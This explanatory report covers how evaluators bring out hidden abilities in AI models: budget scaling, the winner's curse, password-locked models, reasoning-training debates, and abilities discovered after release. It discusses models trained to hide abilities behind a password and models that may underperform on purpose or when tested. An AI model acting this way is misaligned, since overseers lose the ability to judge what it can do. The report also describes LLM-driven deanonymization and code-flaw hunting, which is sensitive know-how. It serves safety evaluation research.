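| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 | 58.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | – | 29.6 |

Opus gained about three points each time its budget doubled, both from $10 to $50 and from $50 to $200. Kimi gained about one point per doubling, so Opus's lead grew from 20 points to 29. Someone who tested both with $10 would rank them correctly but underestimate the gap at larger budgets. These budgets paid for training other models, so the results may not match those from spending more on an agent's own reasoning tokens.

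Giving models more time can also change how they rank. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* follows agents as they search for faster ways to train a small language model, with lower scores being better. After 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro led Claude Opus 4.8 by 3,100 to 3,180. After about three days, Opus led by 3,018 to 3,058. These are the best results from a small number of runs, so another set might come out differently.

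More time can also reverse the ranking of people and AI agents. On *RE-Bench*, an earlier set of seven research engineering tasks, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored slightly higher when both had eight. A two-hour test would have overrated the agents for day-long projects.

Whether two models get equal budgets also depends on whether the budget is measured in tokens or money. According to Hugging Face, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and 10 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash, so giving both models the same number of input tokens means spending 150 times as much on Opus. An evaluator might reasonably fix the number of tokens to compare the models' capabilities, but should fix the spending to find out which model a poor attacker would choose. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting each model's performance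 over a wide range of budgets, which lets readers look up the budget that matters to them.

### The Institute's protocol

With so many levers to try, two teams can test the same model and get very different results simply because one tried harder. In July 2025 AISI published a checklist to make such work more consistent, which AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises. In roughly the order that an experiment would follow, it asks researchers to:

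1. Establish a baseline, meaning the model's score before any improvement, so that there is something to compare the new setup with.
2. Decide which kind of analysis they will use.
3. Run a small pilot study.
4. Keep the tasks they use to develop the setup separate from those they use to score it, and check whether the two sets differ in ways that would distort the result.
5. Look for glaring failures and fix them, make sure that the model uses its tools properly, and keep trying prompting techniques until they run out of ones that might help.
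6. Report the results in a standard format, including the attempts that failed, so that colleagues do not repeat them.

AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft and treats its advice on the more creative steps as provisional. The fifth step is the hardest to standardise because nobody can be sure they have run out of useful ideas. AISI also uses these experiments to represent different attackers, from a novice who tries a few prompts to a skilled group that can build a scaffold and pay for more computing.

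### When the best setup is only the luckiest

Trying many setups can also lead testers to overestimate a model, because the highest score may be partly luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 25 tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of success on every task with every prompt. The prompts are equally good, but their scores will typically vary by about 10 points either way, and the highest will average about 69%. Reporting that score would suggest a 19-point improvement that doesn't exist. With 400 tasks, the highest score would still average about 55%. If the tester tried the best-scoring prompt again on new tasks, its expected score would be 50%.

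Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the usual margins of error do not account for the search that picked the winner. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect by having models rewrite their own prompts and choosing the best rewrite on samples of 8 to 256 questions. When tested on separate questions, the true gains were smaller than the measured ones by about as much as would be expected from random noise.

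Chance may explain some of the gains reported for methods that improve agents. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) repeated the selection step of several such methods with identical candidates. Picking the highest-scoring copy could produce gains as large as the reported ones.

A retest on fresh tasks can separate real gains from lucky ones. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), an automatic method tried 20 edits to a model's instructions for answering questions and kept one. That edit raised the score from 0.620 to 0.776 on the tasks used to choose it, but lowered the score by 3.2 points on fresh tasks. A different method in the same study improved the model's mathematics score by 7.6 points on fresh problems. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) chose a prompt using only 24 tasks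 and confirmed a clear improvement on 500 others, none of which shared a topic with the first 24.

An evaluator can search for better setups as widely as the budget allows if they follow METR's precaution of scoring a setup on tasks that weren't used to develop it. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve scaffolds, takes this precaution and averages three attempts at each fresh task. It also scores the same scaffold twice to measure how much results vary by chance.

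### Deciding when to stop

Once evaluators have confirmed that a model has a dangerous ability, they can often stop testing, because a higher score would not change the conclusion. It is harder to know when to stop if the model keeps failing.

One approach is to see whether the score is still rising. If y(T) is the score with a budget of T tokens, McFadyen and colleagues calculate

growth = (y(T) − y(T/2)) / log₁₀ 2

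Dividing a model's gain in score by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which its budget grew gives the number of points that a tenfold increase would add at the current rate. A rate below one point counts as levelling off. If a model scores 42% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, the rate is 1/0.301, or about 3.3 points, so the score is still rising. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the tests did not measure the most the models could do.

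Scores can stop rising with a larger computing budget for several reasons. On a simulated network with 32 stages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably levelled off because it was too weak to go further. Claude Mythos Preview levelled off near the maximum score, though its practical advantage in hacking is disputed. A test may also have no harder tasks left. AISI reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its narrow hacking suite with only 2.5 million tokens. Or the model may need a different kind of help. On HealthBench, longer runs improved results almost not at all, but a second or third submission often produced a better answer.

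Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 20 attempts at $10 each produce eight successes, each success costs $25. If tripling the budget produces only two more, the cost per success rises to $60. AISI suggests stopping at the budget with the lowest cost per success. That budget suits someone who wants many successes cheaply, but an attacker who needs only one may be willing to spend far more.

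AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra computing stops helping a model complete harder tasks. These budgets will need regular revision, because as the price of a token falls, many more people will be able to afford amounts of computing that once only a wealthy attacker could.

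## When extra help reveals an ability and when it supplies one

If a model fails a test and then passes it with a better prompt, a tool or further training, the help may have revealed an ability or supplied one. A sceptic can object that any model will pass with enough help. If a prompt spells out a proof line by line, the model only has to copy it, and whoever wrote the prompt did the proof. On this view, the ability belongs to the whole system or to its builder, and the original low score was an accurate measure of the model.

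Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) answer part of this objection in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They define a model as possessing a capability if some reasonable prompt gets good answers from it across a representative set of inputs, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself provide the capability. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

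Whether extra help reveals an ability or supplies one matters to a developer because it affects how many people could get the same result, even though it makes no difference to an attacker who has working instructions for a weapon. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability the model already has. Teaching the model a new ability takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict.

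### Judging a piece of help

Evaluators should check how much information the help contains, whether a realistic user could supply it, and whether the gains carry over to tasks the help doesn't cover.

Telling a model to think step by step seems to reveal an ability it already has, because the instruction is short, anyone can type it, and it improves answers to thousands of problems whose solutions it doesn't contain. A hint of the same length, such as "use induction on the number of vertices", can give away the trick to one problem. The hint is useless on most other problems, so it supplies part of the solution.

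Giving a model a search tool partly reveals an ability and partly supplies one. If the model copies a recipe from a web page, the knowledge came from the page, but the skill at searching and reading came from the model. A tester could separate the two by blocking every page that contains the answer. A decision about release should still be based on the score with the tool, because almost any user can provide one.

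When a model has been fine-tuned on a large set of examples, its success on new problems is weak evidence that it already had the ability. A model that learned long division from a million examples can divide numbers it has never seen, but it still learned the skill from the examples. A broad improvement from very little information is much better evidence. Whether a realistic user could supply the fine-tuning set depends on who has it. Most people couldn't collect a million expert solutions, but they could easily download a published collection.

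### Counting the bits

Donoway and her co-authors propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its training examples. Before each example, the model gives a probability to the correct answer. The cost of that answer in bits is −log₂ of the probability, so an answer with a probability of one half costs one bit and a near-certain answer costs almost nothing. The model then trains on the example and moves on to the next. Their measure, excess description length, is

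EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th answer just before it trains on that answer, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum is the total loss on the training answers as the model learned, and n · L is the total loss the finished model would have on n new answers. The difference is the information the model absorbed and can use on new examples.

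Suppose two models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of one bit per answer, and both end at 0.1 bits. One gets there after four examples. Its loss on each of those was 0.9 bits above its final loss, so the EDL is 3.6 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average excess of 0.45 bits, so its EDL is 450 bits. The models score the same as each other both before and after training, but the first probably needed training only to select among skills it already had.

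A single worked example can be enough to show a model which kind of answer the tester wants. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". Their measure, excess description length (EDL), estimates how many bits of what a model learns in training help it with new questions. Memorising random answers therefore adds nothing to EDL. Learning the answer format does add to it, so they recommend counting only the answer itself. The result also depends on the training method, and no fixed number of bits separates revealing an ability from teaching one.

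*Bits That Count* reports that models need orders of magnitude less information to show an ability they already have than to learn one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how much help a model gets by the number of weights that training may change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits per weight, the new values of 100 weights take up 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text.

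### Models with a password

Greenblatt and his co-authors built models with known hidden abilities to check how much elicitation methods miss. They trained a capable model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password. The score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

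They did this for programming, competition mathematics, finding faults in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On the first three tasks, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning must have revealed an ability the model already had.

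Training on one locked kind of problem also usually unlocked the others, even when each kind had its own password. But training on a subject the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the rest.

Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, worked less well. The locked model ended up better than Llama but often far below its full ability, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of some real safety tests, such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which fine-tuned it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the fault-finding task, even training on the reference answers left the locked model far below its full ability, probably because it could not imitate them well. Training on examples in the style of its own best answers closed the gap.

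The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. In one version, they had the model generate 640 answers each round and trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and fault-finding when the locked model's visible answers were good enough for training to build on. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at the subject, and so produced too few correct answers to reward.

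These locks may be easier to open than natural ones. The researchers added them at the end of training, and further training can often undo such changes. In a small experiment with models locked from the start, unlocking took two to four times as many examples, though still few. The researchers had also trained the hidden skill shortly before hiding it, which may have made it easier to find.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the locks harder to open by using circuit-breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted on chosen inputs, in this case those without the password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still recovered the hidden ability, but steering, which adds a signal to the model's internal activity, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked against the new lock. Fine-tuning has an advantage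 here because it can change the weights that produce the lock, while prompting leaves them unchanged.

### The dispute over reasoning training

The same question arises about reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The training data contains final answers but no worked solutions, so the training may only make the base model's best reasoning more frequent.

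*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. It used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

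They concluded that training made success more frequent but reduced the total number of problems the model could solve. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, which uses the written reasoning of a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. This fits the information test, since thousands of worked solutions contain far more information than a list of final answers.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the same improvement without further training. They sample complete answers in proportion to p(x)⁴, where p(x) is the probability that the base model gives to answer x. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

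This method sharpens the probabilities of whole answers, whereas lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model's choices less random, sharpens one token at a time. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer that has a 40% chance overall, and another leads to two answers that have a 30% chance each. Sharpening the first token favours the second opening, which is 60% likely. If each whole answer's probability is raised to the fourth power instead, the first opening is favoured, because 0.4⁴ is about 0.026 and 2 × 0.3⁴ is about 0.016. The method therefore avoids openings that are likely overall but lead only to answers that are each less likely.

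Calculating p(x)⁴ for every possible answer is impossible, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it repeats the same step ten times: it picks a random point in the answer so far, rewrites everything from there, and tends to keep whichever version the base model assigns a higher probability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model.

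| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

The sampling rule contains no mathematics, so any gain must come from the base model. It used nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, although *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy. Sampling at low temperature alone provided 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH500. Some of the wins over reinforcement learning were also against a weak baseline. Reinforcement learning had lowered the programming score of another model, Phi-3.5-mini, from 21.3% to 13.4%.

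### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. The answers to AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen's team had another model check the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

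Guessing can't explain all of the base model's correct answers, though. Yue and colleagues read its successful solutions to 25 very hard problems from a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the problems, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer a different reply. They accept that scores fall, but argue that training can add some abilities while losing others. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it within 256, so further practice on that problem can't raise pass@256. The practice only makes the model's answers less varied, so it stops solving some other problems. They found that during training, the model began to solve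 some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row, but stopped solving a larger number of others.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues concentrated training on problems that the model rarely or never solved. The share of AIME 2025 problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose from 53.3% for the base model to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. A standard training method had lowered it to 46.7%. But the base model may already have been able to solve some of these additional problems, because a problem that it solves on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256.

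Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find out which changes produce the gain. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen model's single-attempt score from 10.0% to 19.3%. Karan and Du's sampling gave no consistent improvement on these harder problems. On MATH-500, the sampling added only two to four points, but the baseline already used a fairly low temperature, so this result is closer to Karan and Du's than it first appears.

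Next they made the base model begin every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. This raised its score to 13.2%, an increase about 35% as large as the gain from training. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits, so by the information test the ability behind this part of the gain was already in the base model. The size of the effect is uncertain, because starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6% and the base model's own score varied by about two points between runs.

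Most of the gain came from later choices. When Zhang and colleagues let the trained model choose the token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, the base model recovered 90.5% of the gain. The trained model chose only about 4% of the tokens, or roughly 250 per answer, but they depended on the problem, so nobody could have written them in advance. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, cut the score to 4.5%. With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61%, and the two combined solved 67.5%.

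Other results from 2026 are mixed. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a one-billion-parameter model through training and found no improvement in how well its internal activity distinguished sound reasoning from mistakes. Yet the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, the opposite of what Yue et al. found. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and present at the end.

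The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes a model better at simple steps until it can combine them into solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the whole problem about 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but a tester who made 20 attempts before training would almost certainly have seen only failures.

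For a safety test, whether extra help reveals an ability or supplies one depends on how many attempts a realistic user can make and check. If an attacker can test 256 exploits, the base model may already have the ability that matters. The experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, so they don't show what much longer training does to the largest models.

### When fine-tuning gives an upper bound

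Fine-tuning did best in the password experiments, so a developer might treat a fine-tuned model's score as the most the original model could do in use. Redwood Research sets out the conditions for this to work, assuming the model and the way people use it stay fixed.

- **The training tasks must expose the problem.** If the model would perform below its ability on the test, it must also do so on the tasks used for fine-tuning. With ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing, a weakness that affects only one task may never appear in training.
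- **Training must penalise poor performance.** Human demonstrations have to be at least as good as the model's best work, or graders have to recognise better work when they see it. This can fail even when people are better overall, because models may do best with methods that no person would use. On the research tasks in RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training them to work like people might make them worse.
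- **The penalty must be enough to remove the problem.** A few expensive demonstrations may not be enough, and a rare failure may have too little effect on the average score for training to correct it. Some abilities may also be out of reach of training, such as learning on the job over a month, if developers can only train on much shorter tasks.

A model might also underperform on purpose or because it recognises that it is being tested.

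The first two conditions match what Greenblatt and his co-authors saw. Training on a subject they had never locked did little to unlock the others, and Llama's weak demonstrations kept the model from reaching its full performance. Fine-tuning can also overestimate a model's ability by teaching it something new. The score is then still an upper bound, but a loose one, and the developer may add safeguards that the original model didn't need. The bound also leaves out what users could add with tools, scaffolds or larger training runs of their own.

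Redwood considers experiments the best evidence that the conditions hold. A developer can hide abilities in several ways, then apply the planned fine-tuning and see how much it recovers. But this works only for abilities the developer can already observe, because a developer can't hide an ability and test its recovery if nobody has found a way to bring it out.

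## Abilities found after a model's release

After a developer releases a model, many more people use it, and some of them find abilities that the developer's tests missed. Users discovered GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's chess ability this way. When interpreting such a case, it helps to know what people believed at release, how long the discovery took, and whether the weights had changed by then or only the prompt, tools or budget.

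### Thinking step by step

When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, researchers knew that it could learn a simple task from a few examples but was poor at problems with several steps. In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a model solved far more of these problems if its answer began with "Let's think step by step". Its accuracy on MultiArith, a set of 600 school arithmetic problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

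The researchers ran the model twice on each problem. The first time, it continued from "Let's think step by step" and wrote out its reasoning. For the second run, they added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to that reasoning, and the model filled in the answer.

Kojima and colleagues measured the jump from 17.7% to 78.7% on text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, with data up to June 2021. People often attribute the result to GPT-3 itself. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 and an intermediate version. The table gives the percentage of MultiArith problems each model solved.

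| Model | Plain question | "Let's think step by step" | Eight examples with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.3 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

The sentence added about 16 points to the original GPT-3's score, but nobody measured this for two years. It added 61 points for text-davinci-002, which was less than a year old when tested. The new training alone raised the score on questions without the sentence by about 14 points. Together, the training and the sentence raised it by 75, much more than their separate effects combined, so the newer training seems to have made the sentence work better. Kojima and colleagues saw no sign that OpenAI had trained the newer models specifically to reason in steps, though they did not know exactly what the training data contained.

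The format of an answer can produce a similar jump by accident. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% without step-by-step reasoning when the prompt ended with "The answer (Yes or No) is", and 54.3% when it ended with "The answer is". With reasoning, it scored 54.8% and 52.3% respectively. A tester who used only the first ending would have credited reasoning with a 42-point gain that came from the format. On MultiArith, changing the ending raised the score without reasoning only to 22.7%, so most of the gain from reasoning on that test was real.

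A similar prompt was already in print. In 2021 Reynolds and McDonell had suggested "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" for a simple arithmetic problem, but did not measure its effect across a test. When Kojima and colleagues tried it on MultiArith, it scored 72.2%. (Beginning with "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%.)

School arithmetic isn't dangerous, but a safety test from 2020 or 2021 could have underrated a model in the same way if it asked for an immediate answer to a problem with several steps. Any user could then have got better answers, at no cost, by asking the model to work through the steps.

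### Guessing who wrote a text

People reveal more about themselves online than they intend to. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. Drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne, and GPT-4 correctly inferred that the writer was there.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, researchers had mentioned the risk that language models could infer personal details from what people write, but Staab and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how well they could do this. Seven months later, they reported a test in which GPT-4 tried to infer eight details, including age, sex, location and income, from the comments on 520 Reddit profiles. Its first guess matched the researchers' labels 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time.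 The researchers had made the labels by reading the profiles, so these figures measure agreement with careful human readers, who could also be wrong.

The labelling took the researchers about 112 hours. They estimate that GPT-4 was 240 times as fast and cost a hundredth as much. They added nothing to GPT-4 except a new prompt. Using commercial software to remove explicit mentions of places, ages, employers and similar details lowered GPT-4's accuracy on location from 86% to 55%, which is still high for text that names no places. Safety training also offered little protection. Meta's models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%.

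Identifying a text's author is harder than guessing the author's age, but two anecdotes suggest that GPT-4's base model could sometimes do it. Eric Drexler, who writes about nanotechnology and AI, tried the model as a writing assistant, and the assistant character it produced kept attributing the text to Drexler. A programmer with a modest following gave the model two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link containing the programmer's name to the draft's online folder.

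Two anecdotes cannot show how often the model would name the right person, because nobody counted the wrong names. But the ability is plausible, because pre-training rewards predicting how a text continues, and knowing who wrote the text helps with that. A tester could also easily miss the ability, because post-training discourages assistants from making bold guesses about people, and a fixed list of questions gives a model little reason to name their author.

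Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how often an AI agent named the wrong person as well as the right one. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from their profiles. They then gave a summary of each profile to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%). When it named someone, it was right about 90% of the time, and it usually gave no name when it was unsure. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

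In a larger experiment, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Their program summarised each person's posts, found the 100 most similar accounts, had a cheap model choose one, and had GPT-5.2 check the match. The table gives the percentage of people the program matched correctly when set so that 90% or 99% of its reported matches were right.

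| Method | At 90% precision | At 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical method | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Similarity search alone | 26.3 | 4.4 |
| With GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort | 55.0 | 36.0 |
| With GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 54.2 | 45.1 |

The jump from 0.1% to 45.1% is between two different technologies, so it isn't an elicitation gap. The elicitation gap in the table is the nine points GPT-5.2 gained at 99% precision by reasoning for longer. That gap disappears at 90% precision.

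These results probably overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page may not have been trying to hide, and may have left more clues than someone who was. When Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' activity between different film forums and used only their film reviews, the program matched just 2.8% of the users at 99% precision.

Even so, this case mattered most directly for safety, since a government could use the method to identify anonymous dissidents and a stalker could use it to find a victim. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator could follow the same clues, but doing so might take hours for each person. A safety test that measured only whether a model could beat an expert would have missed the problem, which is that the work now takes little human time.

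### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 a model on general release disproved a conjecture that Fortune (2026) traces to the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map sends different points near there to different places. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are, and another polynomial map can undo it.

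The counterexample is short enough to write out:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can check by hand.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,299 coefficients besides its constant term, all of which must be zero. Tao considers it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force. The map disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case is still open.

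According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture about six weeks after Anthropic released the model. Alpöge's announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated 20 July, checks the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle.

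The wording of the prompt may have helped. Anthropic reports that the prompt included some encouragement, similar to what Claude received while working on a later mathematical result. Claude was at first sceptical of that result, and Anthropic suggests this may be because Claude's training data presented open problems as hard and AI models as limited. This resembles context-matching, since most texts about a famous open problem do not contain a solution. But the choice of problem and the amount of computing may have mattered more than the encouragement. Testing this would require comparing success rates with and without it.

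Testers could have included the conjecture before release, because the answer was easy to check, but they seldom spend their budget on unsolved problems. Although the counterexample itself has little to do with safety, finding a software flaw can be a similar task, with a difficult search and a quick check.

The table summarises these cases.

| Ability and model | What people knew at release | What they found | Delay | What changed | Did it matter for safety? |
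|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in steps, GPT-3 | Poor at problems with several steps | 3.3% rose to 19.0% | 2 years | Prompt | Indirectly |
| Arithmetic in steps, text-davinci-002 | Better at following instructions | 17.7% rose to 78.7% | Under a year | Prompt | Indirectly |
| Personal details, GPT-4 | A risk that nobody had measured | 85.5% agreement with human readers | 7 months | Prompt | Yes, for privacy |
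| Author's name, GPT-4 base model | No known test | Two anecdotes | Not recorded | Open-ended use of a base model | Possibly |
| Matching accounts, GPT-5.2 | Models could infer personal details | 45.1% matched at 99% precision | About 2 months | Scaffold and longer reasoning | Yes, for privacy |
| Jacobian counterexample, Claude Fable 5 | Conjecture still open | An explicit counterexample | About 6 weeks | The question, and perhaps encouragement | Little |

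### Had older models been able to do what Mythos did?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic said the model had found flaws including a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in another, OpenBSD. Anthropic presented this as a leap in ability. Some sceptics thought that cheaper models could already find such flaws, in which case Mythos had mostly shown that earlier models' abilities had not been fully elicited.

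The evidence that sceptics cited most came from Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort founded AISLE, a company that builds AI systems to find and fix software flaws. AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, along with some background on where the function's data came from, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model explained it fully, another explained it partly, and a third described the code as secure.

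Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But it published its transcripts, and Fort said the tests did not show that the models could find and exploit the flaws on their own.

Critics objected that AISLE had done the hardest part by picking out the right code. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt also mentioned the feature of the code that caused the problem. The FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 source files. Pointing to the right one supplies about 15 bits of information that someone looking for an unknown flaw doesn't have, and pointing to the right function supplies more.

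Another critic gave the corrected version of the FreeBSD function to one of the models, which still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the corrected code in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Overall, the models were only 1.5 times as likely to flag the code when the flaw was there. If one function in 1,000 had such a flaw, being flagged would raise the probability that a function had one from 0.10% to 0.15%.

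### Scanning whole codebases

AISLE answered the first objection by building a simple program that gives a model every file in turn. Nobody has to identify the important file beforehand, because cheap models make it affordable to try them all. According to Fort's *System Over Model*, a model first writes a security briefing on the file, then looks for flaws using examples of common types, and then reviews each suspected flaw several times.

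The team first tried the program on the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. The table shows how three models did in both AISLE tests, out of three runs each.

| Model | Function alone: found the flaw | Function alone: no false alarm after the fix | Whole file: found the flaw | Whole file: no false alarm after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
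| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The extra review removed GPT-OSS-20b's false alarms about this flaw but also led to one missed detection. These differences are rough because there were only three runs. The last column doesn't count false alarms about anything else in the file.

The security company Semgrep ran a test closer to what an ordinary user might try. It gave several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, a coding agent's tools and the files containing the two flaws, and told them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, whereas GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs under AISLE's program. That looks like a large elicitation gap on a single task, although AISLE already knew what the flaw was when it built its program.

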